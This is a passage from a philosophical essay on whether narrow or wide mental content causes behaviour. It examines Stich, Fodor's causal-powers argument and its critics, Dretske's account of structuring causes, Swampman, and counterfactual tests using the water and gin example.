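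Maze and Michell could still say that Lilian's reaching has different causes on the two days. The process that moved her arm began with a glass of water on Monday and a glass of gin on Tuesday. But both processes put her brain into the same state, and they are alike from then until she tastes the gin. Maze and Michell may refuse to call that state a belief, but they need it to explain why she reaches for water on Tuesday when the glass contains gin.

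## The internalist argument that only inner properties cause behaviour

The same state of Lilian's brain causes her to reach for a glass whether it holds water or gin. From cases like this, internalists conclude that if the state of someone's brain determines how she will move, psychologists who want to explain her behaviour should study that state and not her surroundings. Stephen Stich and Jerry Fodor did most to develop this argument, between 1978 and 1991. They agreed that psychology should treat people who are internally identical alike, but disagreed about whether what such people share counts as belief.

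### Stich's replicas

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stich imagined that we could build atom-for-atom replicas of people. Under his principle of psychological autonomy, psychologists may explain a person's behaviour only by properties that she would share with any such replica. Her past and her surroundings are therefore relevant only if they have affected her present physical state.

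Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, because that is what he believes. He may also know it. But if the person who told him had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would still have written the same answer. Stich concluded that whatever knowledge adds to belief makes no difference to what people do.

This contradicts Maze and Michell, who explain behaviour by what people know. They would deny that knowing consists of an inner belief with something added. But Stich's example doesn't depend on that analysis. It requires only that Jones writes the same answer either way, which is hard to dispute.

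Stich argued that the principle excludes most ordinary beliefs too. He believed that he had once tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. A replica of him made a minute ago would say the same if asked, but the replica has never tasted any wine. Stich counted these as different beliefs because one is true and the other false. By his principle, a difference between replicas can't help explain what either of them says. The principle also excludes beliefs about where one is. If someone froze Stich, stored him in Iceland for a century or two and thawed him unchanged, he would still believe that there were strawberry farms nearby.

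Critics pointed out that we don't always count beliefs in this way. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural enough to say they believe the same thing, although they can't both be right. Stich conceded this in an appendix. He restricted his argument to theories on which a belief relates a person to something, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way.

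One could also reply that Stich and his replica do share a purer kind of belief, which amounts to different ordinary beliefs in different surroundings. Stich couldn't rule this out, but he thought that the state they share isn't a belief at all. It can't be true or false, because it goes with a true belief in one of them and a false belief in the other, and it isn't about either man.

He said little in defence of the principle itself. He described it as an assumption that guides modern psychologists, who have had some success with theories that conform to it. He left its metaphysical basis for another paper.

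### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor's 1980 paper *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, which Haugeland (1981) reprinted in *Mind Design*, offers a reason for the principle. It starts from the theory that thinking is computation. A computer works on symbols according to their form, roughly their shape. It alphabetises a list of names whether or not anyone has those names. If minds work like this, they too respond only to the form of their representations, not to whether they are true or what they refer to. Fodor called this the formality condition.

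Fodor illustrated this with a program by Terry Winograd that arranged blocks on request, reported where they were and discussed what it was doing, more or less in English. The blocks didn't exist, but the programmer had set up the machine's memory as if they did, and the program ran just as well. Fodor described it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He thought the fact that people have eyes and hands makes less difference than it seems to. In his view, the senses put new symbols into the mind, and from then on only the form of the symbols matters. A demon who typed in the same symbols would produce the same thoughts.

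Another of Fodor's arguments depends less on computers. The instructions "take an umbrella if it is raining" and "take an umbrella if you believe it is raining" require different things of someone who hasn't noticed the rain. But anyone trying to follow either one will find out as best she can whether it is raining and act on her conclusion. Nobody could set about following the instruction "take an umbrella if it is raining, whether or not you believe it is". Fodor compared this last instruction with the advice to buy low and sell high.

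That seems right about truth, but it is compatible with a person's surroundings influencing what she does. Fodor accepted that they do. He needed to claim only that they influence her behaviour through her senses and brain.

The formality condition still seems to leave content without a causal role. Fodor answered that content and form correspond. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. "I want to marry Jocasta" and "I want to marry my mother" concern the same woman, but they have different forms, which is why only the first leads him to court her. Psychologists can therefore explain what Oedipus does by how he thinks of her, provided that each such difference in how people think of things comes with a difference in form.

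Fodor accepted that thoughts are also about things in the world and that in principle someone could study how this comes about, but he didn't expect anyone to succeed. He argued that a psychologist would have to know that salt is sodium chloride to say what our thoughts about salt are about, and would need the results of every other science to do the same for all our other thoughts. "But who wants to wait forever?" he asked. This argument is much less persuasive. Zoologists learned a good deal about how bees find flowers before botanists fully understood flowers, and anyone who can recognise water can study how a thirsty animal finds it. Fodor thought that a science of such relations would need laws, and that these would have to describe the water in scientific terms. But the laws might need to mention only how water looks and smells.

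### The argument from causal powers

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor gave an argument that doesn't assume minds are computers. The version below is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Narrow Mental Content*.

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their content.
2. Scientists classify causes by their causal powers, meaning what the causes are able to bring about.
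3. A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like inside.
4. Inner duplicates can differ in wide content.
5. So a difference in wide content isn't a difference in causal powers, and psychologists shouldn't classify beliefs by it.
6. So they should classify beliefs by some other kind of content, which inner duplicates share.

The principle that causes act locally supports Premise 3, and so does the way we compare what things can do. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't, because the weight is only about a sixth as heavy there. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger. To find out who is stronger, we would have to test both people in the same gravity. Similarly, Lilian gets water when she turns on a tap and her twin gets XYZ, but if they changed places, Lilian would get XYZ and her twin would get water.

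Fodor gave an example of the kind of classification he wanted to exclude. In his example, every particle in the universe is an H-particle whenever a certain dime of his is heads up, and a T-particle whenever it is tails up. He can change every particle from one sort to the other by turning over the dime. Egan reports in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that Fodor thought a physics that used such properties would be "mad", because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can do.

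But premise 3 is false as it stands, as one of Fodor's own examples shows. A planet is a body that orbits a star, so an exact internal copy of the Earth drifting alone through space would not be a planet. Yet being a planet affects how a body moves and what it can bump into. Since some relations affect what a thing can do, Fodor needed a way to tell them apart from facts about his dime.

Imagining Lilian and her twin changing places doesn't provide one because, as Fodor noticed, if both women asked for a drink, Lilian would be asking for water and her twin for twin-water wherever they were.

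### Fodor's test

In *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991), Fodor proposed a test for when a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power. Baker examines the test closely in *Content and Context* (1994). It applies to two causes that differ in some property and whose effects differ as a result. The difference between the causes is a difference in causal power only if concepts alone don't guarantee that it leads to the difference between the effects, so that someone could understand both differences and still be surprised that they go together.

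Being a planet passes this test. Planets move in ellipses, whereas a rock drifting alone does not, but nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "planet". Astronomers believed for about two thousand years that planets moved in combinations of circles, until Kepler discovered otherwise.

Having a sister fails the test. A man with a sister can father her nephews and his duplicate without a sister can't, but only because of what "sister" and "nephew" mean. Being an H-particle also fails, because the only thing an H-particle can do that a T-particle can't is have the effects of an H-particle.

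Fodor claimed that thoughts about water fail in the same way. Suppose Lilian and her twin each drill a well. Lilian is drilling for water and her twin is drilling for twin-water because they are thinking about different things. But concepts alone guarantee this connection, since drilling that comes from thoughts about water is drilling for water. Otherwise, the two women do the same thing.

This resembles Maze's complaint about explaining drinking by a desire to drink. Davidson's answer, that a physiologist could describe the desire in other terms, doesn't work against Fodor. Fodor was asking about the difference between Lilian and her twin, and a physiologist would describe their brains in the same way.

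Stich found a counterexample to the test. Suppose that water happens to be President Bush's favourite drink. Then Lilian's thoughts are about Bush's favourite drink, her twin's aren't, and only Lilian's lead to drilling for water. This connection isn't a conceptual truth, since Bush might have preferred milk, so the difference passes the test. Fodor had to add a condition to exclude differences that pass only because someone has redescribed them this way.

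Baker argued that wide content passes even the amended test. In English, the word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagined another community in which it applies only to jadeite. Two inner duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching quiz shows, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each has to identify a green stone, which is in fact nephrite, and each replies, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other contestant wins nothing. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and it is not a conceptual truth that this difference wins one of them a prize, since the same answers would have won nothing outside a quiz show.

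The example does meet Fodor's conditions, but it isn't clear that the contestants' beliefs make the difference. The judges disagree because the two communities use "jade" differently. A parrot that squawked the same sentence in both studios would be right in one and wrong in the other without believing anything. Facts about Fodor's dime could have similar results. If a casino paid for pebbles only while the dime was heads up, it would pay for pebbles made of H-particles and not for pebbles made of T-particles, but nobody would say that being made of H-particles gave a pebble any power. So Baker has shown that Fodor's test doesn't rule out wide content as a cause, which he was relying on it to do, but she hasn't shown that wide content causes anything.

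Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, objects that the test needs a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Fodor himself had criticised other views for needing. He adds that many effects of wide content aren't matters of meaning. For example, Stella turned on the tap because she wanted water, but no definition of "water" mentions taps. This is true, but Stella's twin turned on a tap too. The example shows that wanting water makes a difference compared with not being thirsty, whereas Fodor was comparing it with wanting twin-water.

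*Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) raises a more awkward objection. It argues that Fodor interprets his test inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claims. The case of planets illustrates how this could happen. Kepler had to discover that planets move in ellipses, but the concept of a planet includes going round a star. If one connection guaranteed by concepts is enough for a property to fail the test, being a planet fails, just as being a sister does. If one connection that someone had to discover is enough for a property to pass, being a planet passes, but so does wide content, because of the connection in the quiz show example.

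### What narrow content would be

If the argument from causal powers worked, Lilian and her twin would have to share some content, and internalists would have to explain what it is. One suggestion is that the shared content is a description, such as "the clear liquid that falls as rain around here". But words like "liquid" may have wide content too, and replacing them with further descriptions raises the same problem for the words in those descriptions.

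Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is the surroundings in which a person acquired a thought, and the output is the thought's wide content. Given Lilian's history on Earth, the output is that there is water in the glass, while her twin's history gives the output that there is twin-water in the glass. If Lilian moved to Twin Earth tonight, she would go on thinking about water for some time, because she acquired her thoughts on Earth, and she would mistake the local liquid for water.

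Fodor admitted that nobody can put narrow content into words, because any English sentence has wide content. The function also doesn't determine whether a thought is true. Suppose that Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and that both Putnam's Oscar and his twin think "Lake Superior is full of water". Oscar is wrong and his twin is right, although their thoughts have the same narrow content. The content of a belief is supposed to be what the person believes to be the case, but on this proposal it is neither true nor false until we add the thinker's history. Stich's doubt about whether replicas share a belief applies here too.

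One reply uses an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who is sceptical about narrow content. Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks that it contains water. The example has three possible cases. In case A, the lakes where he grew up and the beaker both hold XYZ. In case B, both hold H2O. In case C, the lakes hold H2O but the beaker holds sulphuric acid. Each row of the table shows in which cases his thought would be true if he had acquired it in that row's case.

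| Oscar acquired his thought in | Beaker as in A (XYZ) | Beaker as in B (H2O) | Beaker as in C (acid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | **true** | false | false |
| Case B | false | **true** | false |
| Case C | false | true | **false** |

In each bold entry, the same case determines both what Oscar's thought is about and what is in the beaker. Together these entries make up the diagonal proposition, which is true in A and B and false in C. Oscar knows no chemistry, so he can't tell which row is his, but he thinks that the stuff in the beaker is the stuff he has always called "water". The diagonal proposition captures this thought, which his twin shares. Unlike Fodor's function, the diagonal proposition can be true or false.

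However, the table should include only cases in which Oscar has the same thought, so we need to say what makes it the same. If having the same inner symbol is enough, the table must include a case where that symbol means that dogs have fur, and his thought will be true there as long as dogs have fur. If the thought must have the same wide content, the table must exclude his twin. If it must have the same narrow content, we need to know that content before we can construct the table meant to identify it.

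David Chalmers avoids this difficulty by starting with the possibilities, the countless detailed ways the world could be for all anyone can tell without observing it. On his view, the narrow content of a thought divides these into the ones that fit the thought and the ones that don't. Lilian's belief rules out the possibility that her glass is full of gin, but leaves open the possibility that the clear stuff in the lakes, in the rain and in her glass is all XYZ. If she found out that it was, she would conclude that water is XYZ, not that she had been wrong about the glass. Her twin's belief divides the possibilities in the same way.

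This is a good answer to the complaint that narrow content isn't really content, since a belief that divides possibilities can be right or wrong. But it may not help with causation. Even if a thing's causal powers depended only on its inner properties, it would not follow that every inner property has causal powers. A paperweight's colour belongs to it as much as its shape does, but only the shape affects the mark it leaves in clay. On Fodor's own account, the form of Lilian's brain state is enough to move her arm, and it is hard to see what dividing possibilities adds. If psychologists need only something that inner duplicates share, Stich could say that the form of the brain state already provides it.

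### Sciences that classify things by their relations

Most externalists reject the claim that a thing's causal powers depend only on its inner properties. Burge agreed with Fodor that causes act locally, but denied that scientists must therefore classify them by their inner properties. He imagined two identical organs, one pumping blood and the other pumping waste. If surgeons swapped them, each would do the other's work, so by Fodor's standard they have the same causal powers. Biologists would still call only one a heart, because they care about what an organ does in its normal place. Burge accused Fodor of treating every science as if it were physics. He also argued that David Marr's widely admired theory of vision already classifies what happens in the visual system partly by the perceiver's surroundings. Egan disputes that reading of Marr, although she too thinks Fodor's argument fails.

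Wilson collected examples from other sciences. Doctors classify lead poisoning by what caused it. Biologists assign animals to species partly by ancestry and by which populations interbreed, so two animals could match molecule for molecule and still belong to different species. Something is a taboo because of its place in the life of a community, not because of the movements people make when they break it.

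He concluded that Fodor uses "causal power" in two senses. In the restricted sense, a thing's causal powers depend only on its inner properties, but scientists do not classify things only by these powers. In the extended sense, causal powers include properties such as orbiting a star. Scientists may classify things only by causal powers in this sense, but these powers do not depend only on inner properties. Fodor's argument requires both that causal powers depend only on inner properties and that scientists classify things only by causal powers, and neither sense makes both claims true.

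An internalist could answer that classifying things by their relations is a temporary measure. Physicists replaced weight, which varies from place to place, with gravitational attraction and mass, which belongs to the object. Perhaps psychologists will similarly divide belief into an inner part and a relational part. Wilson replies that not every science can do this. A planet without its orbit is just a large rock, and astronomers show no sign of wanting to replace the concept of a planet.

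Wilson's argument shows that psychologists can classify beliefs by wide content without being unscientific. But a classification can be useful even if the property it is based on has no effect in a particular case. Bankers have good reason to distinguish quarters from counterfeits, although Dretske's vending machine can't. Wilson distinguishes the question of whether scientists cite planets as causes from the question of whether a planet's relation to its star causes anything, but he thinks it is hard to answer yes to one and no to the other. He is surely right about planets, because the star keeps pulling the planet throughout its orbit, but the water's being H2O doesn't act on Lilian's arm in that way while she reaches.

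### Which relations make a difference

Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, thinks that Fodor and Burge argued at too general a level. Fodor gave reasons to think that the relations that distinguish twins make no difference to behaviour, and concluded that no relations do. Burge showed that many relations matter in many sciences, but never showed directly that the relations that distinguish twins do.

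Crawford compares cases to find which properties make a difference to an effect. The Earth would still move in an ellipse if it orbited another star with the same mass at the same distance, but not if it orbited no star. So it matters to the Earth's motion that it orbits a star of a certain kind, but not that the star is the Sun. Similarly, Roxanne, a devotee of Elvis Presley, sees him and asks for his autograph. She would also ask a good impersonator, but she wouldn't ask Elvis if he were in disguise. So it makes a difference to her behaviour that the man she sees looks like Elvis, but not that he is Elvis.

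In the same way, it matters to Lilian's behaviour that there is something in front of her that looks like water, but not whether it is H2O or XYZ. Crawford therefore agrees with Fodor that psychologists should treat her and her twin alike, though not because their brains match. Any two thirsty people, however different their brains, will normally drink a liquid that looks like water to them. On his view, psychological laws should mention the properties of things that people can detect, and these can include relations to things outside them.

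This is the most convincing externalist reply, partly because it is the most modest. The relations Crawford defends are much like those that suited Medlow's account, in which the glass keeps guiding Lilian's hand while she reaches. They offer less support to Michell's view that Lilian's belief relates her to the water's being in the glass, because gin would look the same.

Crawford admits that someone who hallucinated a clear liquid might also reach for it. He replies that when someone reaches for a liquid she really sees, she normally wouldn't have hallucinated it if it had been absent, so she wouldn't have reached. That is a good reason to count the liquid as a cause, but an internalist can still say that it caused her reaching only through its effect on her brain. Crawford's sketches of psychological laws are also rather crude. In one, a thirsty person drinks something because she believes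 it is called "water", so that law doesn't cover dogs or babies.

### Fodor's change of mind

By the mid-1990s, Fodor no longer thought that psychology needs narrow content. In *The Elm and the Expert* he treated content as a relation between the brain and the world, while still holding that the brain responds only to the form of its representations. He therefore had to explain why content and form should correlate, and he argued that facts about the world make them do so. There is no XYZ, so people with the relevant brain state are nearly always thinking about water, and psychologists can tolerate exceptions that occur only in thought experiments.

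Some philosophers still defend the argument that Fodor gave up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2017 defence by Gaukroger. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complain that Fodor underrated narrow content, which they find intuitively plausible because our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever our surroundings. That impression is weak evidence, because if Lilian lived on Twin Earth for long enough, her thoughts would presumably come to be about the local liquid without her noticing.

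Fodor's later position makes people rather like Dretske's vending machine, which relies on counterfeits being rare. The position allows psychologists to explain Lilian's reaching by her belief about water, but it doesn't show that the belief's being about water helped to move her arm. The argument he and Stich began doesn't prove that only inner properties can cause behaviour, or that psychologists need a special kind of content. But none of their critics has described a movement that Lilian makes because her belief is about water, and that she would not have made with the same inner state and stimulation if it had been about twin-water.

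## Whether content explains actions rather than movements

Some externalists accept that Lilian's arm would move the same way whether her belief was about water or twin-water. They think this doesn't matter, because psychologists want to explain what she did and can leave the movement of her arm to physiologists. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) illustrates the difference with the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. If he raised his arm, then it rose, but it could have risen without his raising it, for instance if someone else had lifted it.

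Philosophers call this the dual explanandum strategy (an explanandum is the thing to be explained). It is attractive because the two explanations don't compete. The electrical and chemical properties of Lilian's brain state can explain her movement, while the state's content can still explain her action.

Examples of different actions with the same movements are easy to find. *It Is What You Think* mentions one woman running away from a charging rhino and another trying to win an Olympic race. But their brains presumably differ too, so an internalist can also tell these actions apart. The strategy needs a case in which wide content explains something that the inner state doesn't.

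### Dretske's triggering and structuring causes

Dretske developed one version of the strategy in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When Lilian reaches for the glass, a state of her brain causes her arm to move. Dretske held that her behaviour is the whole process of that state causing the movement, not just the movement. So to ask why she moved her arm is to ask why that brain state caused that movement rather than another one or none.

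A question about why something happens can have two kinds of answer. Ludwig's thermostat turns on his heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets the process going now, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The explanation is that someone once connected the thermostat to the heater, which is the structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the programming explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

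Dretske conceded that a brain state triggers a movement only through its intrinsic properties, not its content, just as a coin releases a drink from a vending machine through its size and weight. He proposed that content instead helps to explain how the brain came to be connected as it is.

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates this with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar produces food when a light is on.

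1. Before any training, one state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on and not otherwise. Dretske says that this state indicates that the light is on, as smoke indicates fire. It doesn't yet make the rat press the bar.
2. The rat sometimes presses the bar by chance. It gets food if the light is on and nothing if the light is off.
3. The food strengthens the connection between pressing and whatever was going on in the brain just before. The indicating state was there each time pressing produced food, so that state becomes connected to pressing.
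4. The state now works as a switch. When the light comes on, the state occurs, and a hungry rat presses the bar.
5. The state gained control of the pressing because it indicated that the light was on. Dretske concludes that indicating this is now its function.

Dretske counts a state with such a function as a representation and, because it controls behaviour, as a simple kind of belief. The function makes error possible. Nothing can indicate a fire when there is no fire, but if something else sets off the rat's state in the dark, the state has failed to perform its function and the rat is mistaken. On this theory, a basic desire for food is the rat's tendency to form such connections when its movements bring it food.

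When the rat presses the bar, the light triggers the process, and the intrinsic properties of the rat's brain state are enough to start its muscles. But the state has this effect because of its past relation to the light. Something similar may have happened to Lilian as a child. One of her brain states usually occurred when there was water in front of her, reaching at those times ended her thirst, and so the state came to control her reaching.

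### Whether learning depends on anything outside

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that even learning depends only on what happens inside the animal. If an experimenter had used an electrode to produce the same brain state at the same moments, and the rat had pressed the bar and tasted food as before, the same connection would have formed without any light. The events in the rat's brain therefore seem to screen off the light, meaning that the light makes no further difference once we hold those events fixed.

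Dretske might reply that the connection still depended on the light. The state would not have come to control the pressing unless it had correlated with the light, and the light with the food. Such dependence may not be enough for causation, but the objection is still not decisive, because the light can help to cause the connection through the rat's eyes and brain, as a thrower breaks a window with a brick.

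Dretske can say that water helps to explain why Lilian's brain is as it is, however, but not that the difference between water and twin-water has any effect on her brain or her twin's. Twin-water ended her twin's thirst in childhood, and this produced exactly the same connections in the twin's brain, so twin-water helps to explain why that brain is as it is. Dretske could reply that each woman's behaviour needs explaining only by her own history. This seems reasonable, since we rarely ask why someone reached for water instead of twin-water.

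Stich raised a different problem: it is unclear which outside condition the rat's brain state has the function of indicating. The state indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed one switch, that a second switch has connected the bar to the dispenser, that pressing the bar will produce food, and that the laboratory has electricity. Stich was happy to exclude the electricity but saw no way to choose among the others. The same problem arises outside laboratories. In Stich's example, a dog named Fido hides in the basement when he hears his master fumble with the lock, because his master both fumbles with the lock and beats him when drunk. Fido's state could have the function of indicating the noise, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

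The choice matters because the content is supposed to explain the connection. If the light had come on while the bar was disconnected, the rat would have learned nothing. If a lamp outside the cage had set off the same brain state whenever the bar was working, the rat would still have learned to press. So the rat's learning depended mainly on the fact that pressing would produce food, but most people would say the state is about the light.

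### Content that comes too late

Ludwig's main objection is about timing. The rat's state acquires its content only when it already controls the pressing, so having that content can't have given it control. It gained control because it had indicated the light, and indicating something isn't the same as representing it. Dretske could solve this by saying that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past. But then smoke would represent fire, and almost everything that has existed for any length of time would represent something.

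Dretske answered at a meeting in 1991 that content acts as a pointer. When we say that the rat's state represents the light, we point to the earlier facts that actually explain the connection. Ordinary explanations often work like this. Someone may say that a man has a bad knee because he is a veteran. He hurt his knee before he left the army and became a veteran, so becoming one didn't injure him. But the word "veteran" points to his time in the army, which caused the injury.

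Ludwig finds this reply implausible and asks why, if it were right, people wouldn't simply mention what the state used to indicate. They don't because they usually know what someone believes without knowing how she learned to act on it. Ludwig's more damaging objection is that if content is only a pointer, it helps us find a cause but isn't one itself.

Even if content helped to set up the connection, the learning was over long before Lilian reached for her glass, and we normally think that what she believes makes a difference when she acts. Dretske (1990) accepted that on any one occasion, an otherwise identical event without the same meaning would have exactly the same effects. He claimed only that meaning helps to explain why events of that type have those effects. *It Is What You Think* objects that this gives up too much, and it does seem to leave content in the position of an electrician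 who connected a thermostat years ago, whose work helps to explain why the house is warm tonight but who is doing nothing now to heat it.

New beliefs are harder still for Dretske. Ludwig points out that someone who believes you have insulted him may return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so learning can't connect his belief with any one movement. Or suppose that Lilian's flatmate tells her that the glass on the left holds bleach. She has never had this belief before, so she has never been rewarded for acting on it. She may still move the glass away from a child, pour its contents down the sink or use them to clean the floor.

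Dretske could say that learning gives a state a role alongside other states, instead of connecting it to a particular movement. Ludwig doubts that reward could do this, because reward responds only to stimuli that reach the body, whereas the role has to suit what the state indicates outside the body. Ludwig may be underestimating learning, since the mice that explored a maze found their way home without having been rewarded for each turn. But an account that covers such cases will be much more complicated than the one about the rat, and Dretske would have to show again that content explains what the animal does.

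### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that he doesn't see how it could have any thoughts. Millikan (2014) quotes the passage in *On Swampkinds*, first published in 1996, alongside a similar story of her own from 1984.

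Dretske had to agree, because no process of learning gave Swampman's brain states their functions. In Dretske's example, a duplicate of Fred appears by a miracle and waves his arm at a fly, exactly as Fred would, but isn't shooing it away. Dretske also imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. Nobody gave the copy's fuel gauge the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so in his view the gauge doesn't represent that amount.

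*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* uses the name "Swampman intuitionists" for philosophers who disagree and think that a creature made like this would have thoughts from the start. If Swampman is thirsty and picks up a glass, it is natural to say that he thinks there is water in it. Ludwig similarly argues that we would be quite comfortable explaining a person's actions by his reasons even if he had existed for exactly five minutes. Ludwig adds that the person could be thirty years old, as long as he hadn't acquired his dispositions through the kind of learning that Dretske described.

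Davidson's history may be relevant to his movements even though Swampman, who lacks that history, moves the same way. If lightning had assembled Ludwig's thermostat and connected it to the heater, the thermostat would work just as well, but a person connected it, and that is why it turns on the heater. Biologists explain things by their histories too. Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, describe three butterflies with the same bottle-green wings. One is green because the colour warns predators that it tastes awful, another because the colour hid its ancestors from predators, and the third for no biological reason. Only the first has warning colouring. Dretske can say that Swampman is like the third butterfly.

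This is a good defence of the claim that history can explain why an animal is as it is, but it doesn't make it any easier to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. *It Is What You Think* argues that once the duplicate's eyes have locked on to the fly, his hand will follow it wherever it goes, so he must be thinking about the fly. That seems right for something he can see, but it helps less to show that he can think about Davidson's friends before he has met them. Dretske could add that Swampman will acquire beliefs as he learns. Until then, though, anyone who predicts what Swampman will do by treating him as having Davidson's beliefs will do as well as someone predicting Davidson. Dretske has to say that explanations of Swampman's behaviour in terms of those beliefs are all false. If they work as well for Swampman as for Davidson, an internalist will naturally conclude that they work because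 of something the two share, which can't be their history.

### Reaching for water as a wide action

Other philosophers apply the strategy without relying on learning. Lilian's arm moves forward, but she is also trying to get water. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts as trying to get water because a belief about water causes her movement. Her twin, who is an inner duplicate, makes the same movement but is trying to get twin-water, which is a different action. The physical properties of Lilian's brain state explain why her arm goes forward, and its content explains why she is trying to get water.

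Macdonald and Macdonald defend a similar pairing, mainly to show that physical properties don't make mental ones redundant. In their view, a single event can have both a mental and a physical property, just as a single patch can be both red and coloured. They argue that an action depends on the mental property and not on the particular physical one. Lilian would not have been reaching for water if she had lacked the intention to do so. If her intention had involved a slightly different brain state, her arm might have moved slightly differently, but she would still have been reaching for water.

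This is a good reason to think that a list of nerve signals can't replace an explanation in terms of what someone intends. But the argument relies on cases where the brain state differs and the intention is the same. The twins have the same brain state but different beliefs, so an internalist could accept the whole argument and still deny that wide content does anything.

The usual objection to wide actions, which also lies behind Fodor's test, is that the connection between belief and action holds by definition, since we call Lilian's movement an attempt to get water only because a belief about water caused it. *Functional Explanations* (2014) sets out a reply like Davidson's about desires, that things can be cause and effect even if our descriptions of them are logically connected. For example, the sun causes sunburns, even though a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

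The same work questions whether this reply is enough. If describing Lilian's reason contributes nothing to a causal explanation of her behaviour, it is hard to see how having that reason could have caused her to act, even if the thing we call her reason did. The example of sunburn supports this doubt, because a sunlamp could have left the skin in exactly the same condition without causing sunburn. When the sun burns skin, it doesn't do anything further to make the burn a sunburn. Similarly, Lilian's brain state moves her arm, and the movement counts as trying to get water because of what the state is about. The content affects how we should describe the movement, but this doesn't give it any further effect on Lilian.

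*It Is What You Think* offers a case in which a difference in content seems to affect more than how behaviour is described. Theo, who lives in Missouri, decides to drive to the Pacific. His twin on another planet, who has the same brain, sets out for the ocean called "the Pacific" there. Theo takes Route 66 through Oklahoma and New Mexico, but on the other planet Route 66 bends up into Colorado. The two men soon make quite different movements, and the paper argues that their intentions, but not the properties of their brains, predict where they will go.

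We can predict where Theo will be next week better by knowing that he wants to see the Pacific than by scanning his brain. But he and his twin steer differently because they see different roads, and the argument that wide content plays no part in causing behaviour applies only to duplicates who receive the same stimulation. If Theo had been driving on his twin's roads, he too would have followed the signs for Route 66 into Colorado.

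### Where behaviour begins and ends

On Medlow's account, the situation of Lilian's knowing about the water causes her to reach. This account also depends on a definition of behaviour, and the definitions differ in what they include.

| Account | What the behaviour includes | What is left outside as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | A brain state, the movement it causes and sometimes later effects, such as the glass's rising | The light that triggers the process and the learning that set it up |
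| Wide actions | The movement, which counts as reaching for water because of the belief behind it | The belief and the desire |
| Medlow | The glass, Lilian's knowledge of it, her movement and the glass in her hand | Nothing about her knowledge, which can cause her movements but not the whole behaviour |

The Sydney realists require a cause to be independent of its effect, and Dretske's account satisfies this requirement best. Lilian's childhood experience of water ended before she reached for this glass, so it can help to explain the whole of her behaviour without being part of it. Those who believe in wide actions treat her belief as separate from the behaviour but define the behaviour by it, so they face the objection about definitions.

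Dretske also has an advantage when Lilian's belief is false. Medlow can't say that Lilian reaches for a glass of gin because she knows it holds water, but Dretske can say that the gin triggered a brain state that came to control her reaching in the past, when it indicated water. Maze and Michell could not accept this explanation as it stands, because it treats her belief as an inner state. They could accept that Lilian's past dealings with water changed her brain, and that the change makes her reach for the gin.

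Medlow's definition, which includes the glass throughout, does better when a friend moves the glass while Lilian is reaching for it. Her childhood explains why she can follow a moving glass, but not which way her hand moves.

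## Testing whether content makes a difference to behaviour

Whatever we count as Lilian's behaviour, we can ask what she would have done if her belief had been different. Many philosophers think such questions are the best way to find out what causes what. On their view, a cause makes a difference to its effect, so changing the cause and nothing else that matters would change the effect.

The words "and nothing else that matters" are important because two things can change together without either causing the other. Rain often follows when a barometer's needle drops, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, a change made to one factor from outside while others are held fixed. The air pressure stays the same, and so does the weather. The pressure therefore screens off the needle, as the events in the rat's brain seemed to screen off the light.

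Holding other factors fixed can also reveal a cause that we would otherwise miss. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* describes an apprentice assassin who shoots his victim while an expert stands by in case he loses his nerve. If the apprentice had not fired, the expert would have, and the victim would still have died, so the death doesn't seem to depend on the apprentice's shot. But if we hold fixed the fact that the expert did not fire, the victim would have lived without the apprentice's shot.

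### Reaching for the glass and drinking water

Suppose Lilian is thirsty and has a glass in front of her. We can vary whether her brain is in the state that normally makes her reach for a glass of water, and whether the glass holds water or gin.

| Brain state | In the glass | Does she reach? | Does she drink water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Water | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Gin | Yes | No |
| Absent | Water | No | No |
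| Absent | Gin | No | No |

Whether she reaches depends only on her brain state. If P(reach | state, water) is the probability that she reaches given the brain state and water in the glass, then

P(reach | state, water) = P(reach | state, gin) = 1.

So the brain state screens off the water, although the water may still be an earlier cause of her reaching.

Drinking water is different:

P(drinks water | state, water) = 1, but P(drinks water | state, gin) = 0.

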